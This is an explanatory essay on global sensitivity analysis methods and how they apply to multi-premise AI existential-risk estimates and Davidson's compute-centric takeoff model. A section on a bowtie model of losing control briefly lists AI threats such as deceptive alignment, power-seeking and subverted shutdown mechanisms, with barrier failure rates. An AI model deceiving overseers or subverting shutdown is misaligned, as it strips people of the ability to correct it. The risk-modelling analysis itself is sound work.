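For the three premises, a row of A might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a risk of 5.4%, and the matching row of B might be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives 8.4%. The hybrid row for premise 3 is 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which is B's row with A's value for premise 3, and it gives 2.1%. The 6.3-point difference between B's row and the hybrid row comes from premise 3 alone.

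Step 4 works because the variance of the conditional average equals this covariance, as *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) explains. The formula in step 5 comes from the statistician Michiel Jansen, and specialists recommend it for total-order indices, according to *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024).

The two tables take 2N runs and the d hybrids take N each, so the total is N × (d + 2). Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, used 512 rows for ten parameters of a tumour model, or 6,144 runs. That is a small sample compared with the hundreds of thousands that *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) describes as typical. A model that only multiplies probabilities finishes that many runs in seconds.

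### A climate-economy model as an example

Climate economists have used the procedure for years on models that resemble AI takeoff models, with uncertain growth rates and feedback between technology and the economy. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (Arandjelović, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) applies it to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of how growth, carbon emissions, temperature and damage affect one another.

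They gave distributions to five inputs: productivity growth, the carbon intensity of the economy, the sensitivity of temperature to carbon, the damage done by warming, and a coefficient for how the biosphere and upper oceans store carbon. Under Nordhaus's bell curve, the damage coefficient has a 2.3% chance of being negative, which would make warming good for the economy, so they cut off the lower end. Solving the model took up to 18 hours on a 64-core machine, but after that they could simulate 500,000 possible futures in about an hour.

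The table gives the first-order index and then the total-order index, in per cent, for four outcomes. I leave out carbon intensity, which never exceeds 1%.

| Outcome | Productivity | Temperature sensitivity | Damage coefficient | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0 / 0 | 37 / 42 | 55 / 61 | 3 / 3 |
| Temperature, 2100 | 1 / 2 | 62 / 64 | 13 / 14 | 21 / 21 |
| Emissions, 2100 | 4 / 10 | 40 / 49 | 44 / 53 | 2 / 2 |
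| World output, 2100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from one more tonne of emissions. A planner interested in world output would build scenarios around productivity alone, while a planner interested in temperature could ignore productivity. Arandjelović and colleagues suggest dropping the uncertainty in carbon intensity because its total-order index is negligible for every outcome.

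Interactions also grew with the time horizon. The first-order indices for emissions add up to more than 95% in 2020 but slightly less than 40% in 2150, so the factors individually explain much less of the uncertainty in distant outcomes.

The indices also depend on the input distributions, which the analyst often has no firm basis for choosing. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) addressed this by analysing DICE under several candidate distributions, and climate sensitivity ranked first under all of them. An input that ranks first under every reasonable distribution is a much safer choice of axis than one that does so under only one.

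### Sampling error and a check on published indices

With small samples, pick-freeze can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative share. For an input whose first-order index is near zero, the standard error is roughly 1/√N, or about 0.03 with 1,000 rows and 0.003 with 100,000. With 1,000 rows, an analyst could hardly tell premise 1, whose index is 0.035, from an input that has no effect.

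The usual way to estimate the error in the indices is the bootstrap, which thousands of times redraws rows at random from the completed runs and recalculates the indices. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each index without any new runs. Two inputs whose intervals overlap heavily should count as tied.

A narrow interval doesn't prove that an index is right. *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2021) analysed total carbon emissions from 2018 to 2100 with 17 parameters and 100,000 rows, using 3.6 million runs in a design that also estimated interactions between pairs. Its 95% intervals are at most 0.01 wide. It reports a total-order index of 0.76 for the rate of technological progress, whose first-order index was not significant, while the first-order indices of other parameters add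 up to about 0.65. The sum is about 1.41, but with independent inputs it can't exceed 1, because one input's total-order index and the first-order indices of all the others measure separate parts of the output's variance.

The cause isn't clear, but it may be correlation between parameters. After modellers fit parameters to historical data, some combinations no longer make sense, and swapping a single column can reintroduce those combinations and produce extreme results. The group's revised paper, *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions*, keeps the broad finding that economic and technological parameters interact strongly and that population matters less. That finding is plausible, but I wouldn't rely on the exact shares in the earlier version.

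### Cheaper choices

**Correlation.** An analyst who has already done a Monte Carlo run can correlate each input with the result without running the model again. For a product of independent premises, the squared correlation equals the first-order index, so one ordinary sample is enough to estimate the whole first-order column of the three-premise table. In other models, she can use rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the sorted list and so works for curved relationships. Rank correlation is enough to rank inputs when the result always rises or always falls as each input increases. It fails when an input's effect changes direction. For example, the correlation could be zero for one developer's lead in an AI race, even though the lead matters a lot. Correlation also doesn't measure interactions.

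**Morris screening** starts at a random point, moves each input one step in turn, and records how the output changes. It then repeats this from other starting points. Ten starting points and 17 inputs need only 180 runs. A large average change, ignoring signs, marks an influential input. If the changes differ a lot between starting points, the input either interacts with others or has a curved effect, but the results don't show which. Rohr and Nardini write that the method ignores interactions, while Saltelli and colleagues class it as global because it samples many locations. Both descriptions are partly right, since the method can reveal that interactions may exist but can't measure them. It is enough for shortening a long list of inputs when the model is slow.

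**Surrogate models.** When each run takes hours, the analyst can fit a simple approximation to a few hundred runs and calculate the indices from the approximation. Panin points out that the accuracy of the indices is then harder to judge because errors in the approximation add to the sampling error.

Pick-freeze needs specially built tables, so it can't reuse runs from an earlier study. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) covers estimators that can, provided the inputs are independent.

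### When the inputs depend on one another

All the shares so far assume that learning one input reveals nothing about the others. Suppose a result is the sum of two equally uncertain inputs with a correlation of 0.6. If the inputs were independent, each would have a first-order index and a total-order index of 0.5. With the correlation, each first-order index is 0.8, because learning one input also reveals much about the other. Each total-order index is 0.2, because little uncertainty about the result remains once the analyst knows the other input. The first-order indices add up to 1.6, and each input's total-order index is smaller than its first-order index, so neither index is a share in the ordinary sense.

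The first-order index still measures the value of learning one input. An analyst who wants shares that add up has two options.

The simpler option is to group inputs that move together and treat each group as a single input. Pick-freeze then copies all of the group's columns at once, as *Randomized pick-freeze for sparse Sobol indices estimation in high dimension* (2014) describes. The shares regain their plain meaning as long as the groups are independent of each other. Grouping also reduces the number of runs. In the three-premise example, premises 2 and 3 together have an index of 0.93, which includes the interaction between them. However, the group index doesn't show which input in the group matters more.

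The other option is Shapley effects, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. Learning the inputs one at a time removes the output's variance in steps. An input's Shapley effect is the share removed at its step, averaged over every possible order. In the correlated pair, learning an input removes 0.8 of the variance if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so each has an effect of 0.5. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. For the three independent premises they are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65, because the rule splits each interaction equally among the premises involved.

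However, a Shapley effect no longer measures how much learning an input's value would reduce uncertainty about the output. It can also be positive for an input that the model doesn't use, because that input is correlated with one that matters. The calculation involves every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have over a million subsets.

Grouping seems the better choice for scenario work because the planner needs a few broad factors anyway. But both methods need an estimate of how the inputs are correlated, and for AI risk that estimate is mostly judgment.

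### Yes-or-no outcomes and long tails

Some models simulate whether an event happens instead of calculating its probability. If the computer drew the three premises and then tossed weighted coins to decide whether a catastrophe occurred, 8% of runs would have an outcome of 1 and the rest would have an outcome of 0. The variance would be 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074, with only a tenth of it coming from uncertainty about the premises and the rest from the coin tosses. Premise 3's first-order index would therefore fall from 0.57 to 0.06.

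The remedy is to average out the random variation first. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) does this for a disease model by running several simulations for each set of input values and using the average result.

First-order indices can be misleading for a yes-or-no outcome, even when the inputs fully determine it. Suppose a takeoff lasts less than a year only if three independent inputs all fall in the top tenth of their ranges, which happens in one run in a thousand. Each input has a first-order index of about 0.01 and a total-order index of about 0.90, so a planner who looked only at the first-order indices would conclude that none of the three mattered.

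For rare events, sorting the runs by whether the event happened and comparing the distribution of each input between the two groups is often more informative. Saltelli and colleagues list this method, Monte Carlo filtering, among the global ones. Similarly, Rohr and Nardini's program groups tumour simulations into four typical patterns of growth, then tests which parameters differ between the patterns. This is close to what a scenario planner wants, because each pattern is a candidate scenario and the parameters that separate the patterns are candidate axes.

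Variance is also a poor measure when results have a long tail. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), Sobol indices describe fluctuations around the mean and are less suitable when the analyst cares about the median, a quantile or the tail. In Davidson's takeoff model, the 90th percentile is 9.6 years above the median, while the 10th is only 2.1 years below it. The variance therefore mostly reflects what makes takeoff slow, so a planner worried about a takeoff of a few months could choose the wrong axes.

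As with a tornado diagram, the analyst can switch to a logarithmic scale, on which the step from six months to one year counts as much as the step from five years to ten. The logarithm also turns a product into a sum, which removes the interactions between its inputs. If the three premises follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, their shares on the logarithmic scale are 0.03, 0.28 and 0.69, which add up to 1. The premises rank in the same order as before, but in other models the order can change. Where neither scale suits the decision, the analyst can use the moment-independent measures described by Saltelli and colleagues, which compare the whole distribution of results before and after fixing an input.

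## What sensitivity analyses of multi-premise AI risk estimates have shown

Few people who estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of several premises then vary those probabilities systematically. Three exceptions are a survey-based essay from 2022, a 2023 version of Carlsmith's argument built in modelling software, and a 2026 study of how humans might lose control of AI by 2070. Nobody has data on how often AI systems take over, so all three took their ranges from people's opinions or writing.

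### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

Martin, Chrisman and Englander's *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) rebuilds Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram and lets users change its inputs. Users set a slider for each of the six premises and can compare their result with those of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, whose median total is 9.15%.

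The model treats the reviewers' answers as a sample from a wider population of possible expert opinions. For each premise, it works as follows:

1. Convert every reviewer's probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 10% becomes about −2.2.
2. Measure the variance of those log-odds.
3. Draw a bell curve with that variance, centred on the reviewers' median or on the answer of any one person the user picks.
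4. Take random values from the curve and convert them back to probabilities, which always fall between 0 and 100%.

Multiplying the six draws gives one synthetic expert's estimate of the risk, and repeating this many times gives a distribution. About 10% of the synthetic estimates are above 17%, and about 5% are above 27%. In one published plot, half are below 1%, which is far below the real reviewers' median.

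Part of that gap probably comes from drawing the premises independently. If the reviewers fell in the same order, from least to most worried, on every premise, the median of the products would equal the product of the medians, which is 9.6% for the nine reviewers who answered every question. Independent draws remove any correlation between a reviewer's answers. They can combine one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's optimism about disempowerment, and a single low answer is enough to make the whole product small.

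The model also lets users include outside views, which judge an argument by the track record of similar arguments. Some lower the estimate, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, while others raise it, such as the observation that humans displaced less intelligent species. The user turns these considerations into a credence between 0 and 1 and chooses its weight relative to Carlsmith's chain of premises. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

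That weight is also an uncertain input, and it can matter more than some of the premises. Suppose the chain gives 9%, the outside view gives 1%, and the model takes their weighted average. Weights of 3 to 1 in favour of the chain give 7% and weights of 1 to 3 give 3%, which differ by a factor of 2.3. Varying the incentives premise over the reviewers' range changes the result by a factor of 1.8.

The model has no separate inputs for interventions. Martin and colleagues list estimating the value of mitigation policies as a benefit of modelling, and Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced artificial intelligence* describes quantifying the impact of interventions as continuing work. For now, a user who wants to test a policy has to guess which premises it would affect and move those sliders by hand.

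The article also doesn't rank the six premises by importance, though readers can work out a ranking from the model.

### Why a typical draw falls below the mean

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. The fund wanted essays that might change its estimate of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI, and said that a figure below 3% would be a major change.

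Because the question assumes that AGI exists, Bates dropped Carlsmith's timelines premise. The question was also only about AI that is out of control, so he added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. He then surveyed readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk and got 42 responses, 14 of them from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert. The contest version, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives these averages:

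| Premise, given the ones above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment is hard | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately tasks the AI with catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Containment fails and the AI disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
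| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

Bates argued that multiplying averages hides the uncertainty about each one. He borrowed a procedure from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six premises, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

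His headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. He calculated it by converting each product to odds, averaging the logarithms of those odds, and converting the average back to a probability. The geometric mean is much closer to the typical draw than the arithmetic mean is.

A simpler case shows why the typical draw is so low. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, so each has a mean of 60%. The number of premises that come out at 30% determines the product:

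| Premises at 30% | Share of draws | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 18% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.07% |

The mean of the products is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, but the median is only 2.0%, and two-thirds of the draws fall below the mean. Changing one premise from 90% to 30% divides the product by three, and changing it back multiplies it by three, so the increase is larger than the decrease in percentage points. Starting from 5.9%, dividing by three removes about 4 points and multiplying by three adds about 12. A few draws therefore land far above the rest and pull the mean up. The 11% of draws with no more than one premise at 30% account for more than half of the mean.

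Bates attributes the effect to the fact that probabilities can't exceed 100%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the sixth answer can't raise that product. His checks fit this explanation. When he varied Carlsmith's numbers by no more than 1% either way, the skew disappeared. When he merged premises to leave four instead of six, there were fewer extremely low draws, but the geometric mean barely changed.

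### Mean or median

Several readers objected to the 1.6%. One pointed out that 7.6% of Bates's draws put the risk above 35%. If each draw is a world people might be living in, those draws alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Another reader, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no role in the contest, illustrated the objection with a bet in which the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet gains $5 on average at 25% but loses $11 on average at 9%, so someone who used the geometric mean would turn down a good bet.

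Bates's 18.7% and 1.6% differ partly because he averaged differently in each case. The 18.7% is the product of the premises' geometric means. When a reader asked for the product of the arithmetic means, Bates got 9.74%, close to the 9.65% mean of his 5,000 draws, so sampling had almost no effect on the mean.

Martin and his co-authors explain the agreement with an identity:

E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + cov(x, y)

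The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which is zero when the premises are independent. So adding uncertainty around unchanged means leaves the mean risk where it was. They demonstrated this by gradually increasing the uncertainty around Carlsmith's values. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. (It dipped slightly because they had held each premise's median fixed instead of its mean.)

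They also noted that more uncertainty raises the median risk, rather than lowering it, if the modeller multiplies the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe. I would not treat a figure as a measure of danger if it can rise or fall depending on how someone words the premises.

The Fermi paradox is different because Sandberg and his co-authors estimated how likely it is that humans are alone in the galaxy. That probability is the share of draws with fewer than one other civilisation, and it rises with more uncertainty. The chance of an AI catastrophe is an average over the draws, which does not necessarily rise with more uncertainty.

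Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that his main point was about the distribution. He compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder tells the buyer that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk and all others have a 1% risk. The buyer should find out who did the wiring and then either rewire the house or stop worrying, because a plan designed for a 10% risk would suit neither kind of house.

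This is a good argument for scenario planning, since planners want to prepare for distinct worlds instead of an average one. But the survey doesn't show that there are two kinds of world. One reader imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks survival depends on a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, with a 99% chance of survival in one case and 1% in the other. Only the second believes in distinct worlds, but Bates's method can't distinguish them because their answers are the same. His distribution shows how much people disagree, which is weaker evidence about how likely a low-risk world is.

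On the narrow question, the objectors are right. A decision-maker who needs one number for the risk should use the mean.

### Which premises separate low-risk draws from high-risk ones

To find the premises that matter most, Bates compared the draws with a risk below 3% to those above 35%, a method similar to Monte Carlo filtering. If a premise has the same distribution in both groups, learning more about it won't help much in telling low risk from high risk.

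The low-risk and high-risk curves for incentives almost overlap. The curves for alignment difficulty differ more, because answers of 20% or less are common among the low-risk draws and almost absent from the high-risk ones. Bates concluded that it would be most informative to learn about two other premises, containment and whether anyone deliberately tasks the AI with catastrophe. He put containment first because a deliberate catastrophe would still kill most people, and his model excludes such a catastrophe only because the AI is under control.

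A planner may not want to set deliberate misuse aside, as Bates does. In his model, a higher chance of misuse lowers the estimated risk, because it moves catastrophes into a category that he doesn't count. If the model counted catastrophes of any kind, misuse would raise the risk instead. Misuse could make a good scenario axis, since preventing it calls for different policies than preventing accidents.

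The contest version is inconsistent about which premise ranks first. Containment comes first in the results, but in the summary the "best early differentiator" between low-risk and high-risk worlds is the chance that alignment is easy. The two premises are probably too close to rank, as they were in the tornado diagram of the reviewers' ranges.

Bates also attributes almost all of the gap between experts and the full group (18.7% versus 29.6%) to containment. On a logarithmic scale, where the premises' contributions add up, containment accounts for about 62% of the gap, and the premise about deliberate tasking accounts for another 22%.

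A few very low answers strongly affect the result. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of responses to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Containment was then the only premise whose answers still spanned an order of magnitude. This makes containment's high rank more credible than the geometric mean, which changed by a factor of four.

Independent sampling also spreads the low answers across many draws. Only 10 of the 42 respondents gave any answer below 10%, but they gave 19 such answers between them. If the answers are mixed at random, at least 37% of the draws will contain one, compared with 24% of the real respondents. The effect on the headline figure is modest. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers without mixing them, the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%, although missing answers make the comparison inexact. He acknowledges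 in the contest version that the method is "incredibly brittle" when premises are correlated.

### A bowtie model of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 uses bowtie analysis, a method from industrial safety. A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, in this case humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The threats that could cause the event and the barriers meant to stop them are on the left, and the consequences and the barriers meant to limit the damage are on the right. A fault tree calculates the probability of the event from the left side, and an event tree follows the consequences on the right.

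There are six threats: runaway self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment (an AI that behaves well until it can safely stop), permanent lock-in of the wrong values, subverted shutdown mechanisms, and malicious misuse. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing. For deceptive alignment, the starting probability is 20%, and the barriers are corrigibility training (training an AI to accept correction), interpretability and monitoring, and scalable alignment techniques:

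0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The model adds up the six paths. The study gave every input a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values, and ran 1,000 simulations. The median probability of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

The study then moved groups of related inputs to the ends of their ranges and drew a tornado diagram with five bars. The inputs in its appendix make it possible to calculate bars for two groups that it left out:

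| Group | Inputs moved | Change in the risk | In the study's diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities of all six threats | 6 | −36% to +40% | Yes |
| Limits on compute and model scaling | 3 | about ±11.5% | No |
| Scalable alignment techniques | 3 | ±10.5% | Yes |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 2 | about ±7% | No |
| International governance | 2 | about ±6% | Yes |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 2 | −5% to +6% | Yes |
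| Access control and licensing | 1 | about ±4% | Yes |

The changes are relative to the central estimate, so the top bar runs from 8.2% to 17.9%. Alignment techniques rank second, but limits on compute would have ranked second if the study had included them.

Threats rank first largely because the study pooled all six of them but split the barriers into small groups. When the threats are taken separately, misuse has the widest bar, at 2.5 percentage points, slightly narrower than the 2.7 points for alignment techniques. If all 17 barriers were pooled too, their bar would run from about 7% to 22%, wider than the one for the threats.

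A barrier group ranks high mainly because it appears on more paths, or on paths that carry more of the risk. Alignment techniques and compute limits each appear on three paths, and access control appears on one. The uncertainty of each barrier has little effect on the ranking, because every barrier's range extends ten percentage points either side of its central value.

The evidence for the numbers is also thin. The study drew them from Carlsmith, expert surveys, policy reports and forum pages, but according to its notes, 12 of the 23 inputs on the left side had no direct quote behind them. For example, it inferred a 60% failure rate for sandboxing (isolating an AI from outside systems) from accounts of a game in which someone playing an AI tries to talk a guard into releasing it. It derived the 15% for runaway self-improvement from a survey's median estimate of about a 50% chance of AGI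 by 2060. Someone else could reasonably choose quite different numbers from the same sources.

The study's interval is narrow because the model draws 23 inputs independently, so high and low values mostly cancel out. The study instead takes the narrowness as a sign of robustness. The model draws the failure rate of alignment techniques separately for each of three threats, though a technique that fails against one would probably fail against the others. With every input at its low end the risk is about 4%, and with every input at its high end it is about 30%. The study also notes that its result agrees with expert estimates, but it took many of its inputs from the same experts.

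The right side of the diagram also has a problem. The study reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale, given that humans lose control, and concludes that mitigation is mostly effective. But its formula already multiplies severity by the probability of losing control. Dividing by that probability gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up the scores of six consequences. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well mitigation would work.

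The bowtie's list of threats and barriers could be useful in a workshop. Its ranking is not a good basis for choosing axes.

### The premises that keep coming out on top

Only the analyses based on Carlsmith's chain have rankings that can be compared closely. In the tornado diagram of the reviewers' ranges, disempowerment and alignment difficulty have the widest bars. In Bates's survey, the top factors are containment (the equivalent of disempowerment), alignment difficulty and deliberate misuse. The bowtie study also puts alignment techniques near the top, though for the reasons above this adds little support. Other recent work gives estimates but no ranking. For instance, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) makes rough estimates of the probability of doom from the ways humanity might survive.

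The reviewers and Bates's respondents answered versions of the same questions, and many in both groups know the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking holds up when different people answer, but it might not if the risk estimate were broken into different premises.

Disagreement explains only part of the ranking. The table below compares how far apart the reviewers are with how much their disagreement changes Carlsmith's result, using the reviewers' ranges without the highest and lowest answers. The Analytica model measures disagreement in odds.

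| Premise | Reviewers' range | Ratio of the odds at the two ends | Ratio of the results at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 20% to 90% | 36 | 4.5 |
| High-impact failures | 30% to 90% | 21 | 3.0 |
| Catastrophe | 70% to 98% | 21 | 1.4 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% to 75% | 17 | 5.0 |
| Incentives | 50% to 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Timelines | 30% to 77% | 8 | 2.6 |

The reviewers disagree most about disempowerment, whether the spread is measured in odds or percentage points. Alignment difficulty ranks fourth by odds, but it changes the result by the largest ratio because its range reaches down to 15%. The reviewers disagree as much about catastrophe as about high-impact failures, but catastrophe has little effect on the result because moving one factor from 70% to 98% changes a product only slightly. So a premise affects the result most when experts disagree about it and some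 of them think it is unlikely.

All of these ranges are opinions, so the rankings measure recorded disagreement, weighted by the arithmetic of the chain. Workshop participants who went through the Analytica model noticed that alignment can be hard while some developers still succeed at it. Anyone estimating the later premises then has to average over very different situations, including ones where aligned systems help with defence, where visible accidents have already led governments to act, or where a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. Two experts who give 20% and 90% for disempowerment may disagree about how fast AI will improve, how well governments will react, or whether defenders will have good AI. A planner would need to ask them which it is before using disempowerment as an axis, because the width of the bar doesn't show the reason.

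## What sensitivity analyses of compute-centric takeoff models have shown

Tom Davidson's takeoff model tries to calculate how fast AI will improve, which is one of the things those two experts may disagree about. Earlier sections used a simplified version in which AI does none of its own research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents a fuller version, called the Full Takeoff Model, and ranks the inputs that most affect how long takeoff lasts. Some of Davidson's 2023 settings have turned out to be wrong, so it's now possible to check whether those were the inputs that ranked highest.

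### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The model extends an earlier forecast, Bio Anchors, which estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI partly from comparisons with the brain. A shorter account, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes two major changes. Algorithms and hardware now improve in response to research spending instead of at a steady exponential rate, and AI speeds up progress before it can do every task.

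The simulation moves forward in small steps of time. In each step, the computer does the following:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It looks up the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with this much effective compute can do. On Davidson's central settings, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them, both counted in terms of 2020 algorithms.
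3. It checks that there is enough computing power to run the copies of AI needed to replace the people doing those tasks. There usually is.
4. It adds the work of AI to human work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, and moves people to the tasks that AI can't do.
5. It raises software efficiency and FLOP per dollar according to the research done, and raises spending on chips as the economy grows. The next step starts from these new values.

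Investors also "wake up" to the value of AI once it can automate about 6% of tasks. After that, human effort in software research grows by 25% a year and in hardware research by 17%. The share of the world's computing power used by the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

In step 4, AI helps only a little at first but a great deal by the end. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which on the central settings can raise the multiple to as much as 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64. The exponent depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit total output.

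The model also includes bottlenecks that AI labour can't remove. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI with no additional machinery would raise world output only about sixfold, though it would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

He built up his estimate of takeoff in stages:

| Version of the model | Years of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, at a roughly constant speed | 8 |
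| Human investment only, with more of the delays and bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI automation added, with best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Random draws for the inputs, leaving out impossible combinations | 4 |
| AI research allowed to be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

Adding AI automation makes the largest change, cutting the time by a factor of about 2.5. A ranking of inputs doesn't include this effect because adding automation was a decision about the model's structure.

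### Three ways to measure takeoff

The headline outcome is the number of years from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. A task counts as automated once AI could "readily" automate it, meaning that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The median is 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research figure is longer because the model puts some weight on AI research being much easier to automate, in which case AI could automate 20% of research tasks well before 20% of tasks in general.

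The second outcome is the date of full automation. The third is the ratio between successive doubling times of world output. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's summary, takes this measure from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. The report counts ratios of 4 or more as a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less as a slow one. None of the world's five doublings since 1913 had a ratio as high as 2.

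The ratio avoids the arbitrary choice of 20% as a starting point, but it is harder to picture and depends on AI's use as well as its capability. In the model's median results, world output takes 21 years to double a decade before full automation, and about eight months one year before. Davidson thinks this growth is too fast because the model leaves out deployment delays. A planner interested in economic disruption should therefore treat the ratio with more caution than the number of years.

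### The seven most important inputs

Davidson moved each input from a "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, to an "aggressive" one, which makes it faster, while holding the others fixed. He concluded that these inputs matter most for the length of takeoff, in this order:

1. **Training requirements**, meaning the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. The central value is 10³⁶ FLOP.
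2. **The effective FLOP gap**, with its central value of four orders of magnitude.
3. **The parallelisation penalty**, which describes how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. At the default of 0.7, doubling the effort speeds up progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times. At 0.1, it speeds up progress by only 7%.
4. **Returns to software research.** Each doubling of cumulative effort yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Estimates in the full report range from about 1 to 2 after adjustments.
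5. **How much easier it is to automate AI research** than the rest of the economy. Allowing for this possibility took the median takeoff from four years to three.
6. **How much the tasks that AI can't do hold up research.**
7. **How far extra thinking time can replace training.** A developer can sometimes match a larger model by running a smaller one for longer, and this input caps how far that can go.

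The top of the ranking is surprising, because the distance to fully capable AI had no effect on the length of takeoff in the simplified version used earlier. It does in the full model, mainly because developers can quickly increase the largest training run by giving it a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can only grow so far. In 2023 it had room to grow by three to four orders of magnitude, which Davidson expected to fall to one or two by 2030. If AI is easy to train, takeoff begins while much of this room is left.

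By his approximate figures, effective compute rises by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, excluding growth in the share of chips and any help from AI itself. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years to cross if the share can't grow, 7.5 years if its growth can supply one order of magnitude, and five if it can supply two.

Davidson also ran the whole Monte Carlo simulation again with a lower distribution of training requirements:

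| Result | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2034 |

Reducing the training requirement by a factor of 100,000 shortens the median takeoff by a little over a year but brings full automation forward by almost ten years. The seventh input, AI's ability to trade thinking time for training, also affects the date more than its place in the list suggests. Davidson found that including this tradeoff brought his best-guess date forward by about five years, which probably explains why people quote both 2040 and 2044 as the model's date for full automation.

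### How far to trust the ranking

Epoch AI, the research institute that programmed the model, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. An outside reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, objected that an input's effect may differ when the other inputs aren't at their defaults. The reviewer asked for each input's effect averaged over all values of the others, for the same calculation on pairs of inputs, and for the correlation of each input with the result across the Monte Carlo runs. The averaged effect is similar to a first-order index. The correlations would have required almost no extra computation because Epoch had already run 10,000 simulations.

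The effect of changing one input to a takeoff model can depend on the values of the others. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critical review, argues that the parallelisation penalty should be much more severe because AI attracts duplicated and poorly directed research. Changing it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 on the best-guess settings. A commenter who repeated the test found a delay of two years on the aggressive settings and three on his own. The reviewer agreed that the delay depends on the settings and added that it exceeds five years on the conservative ones.

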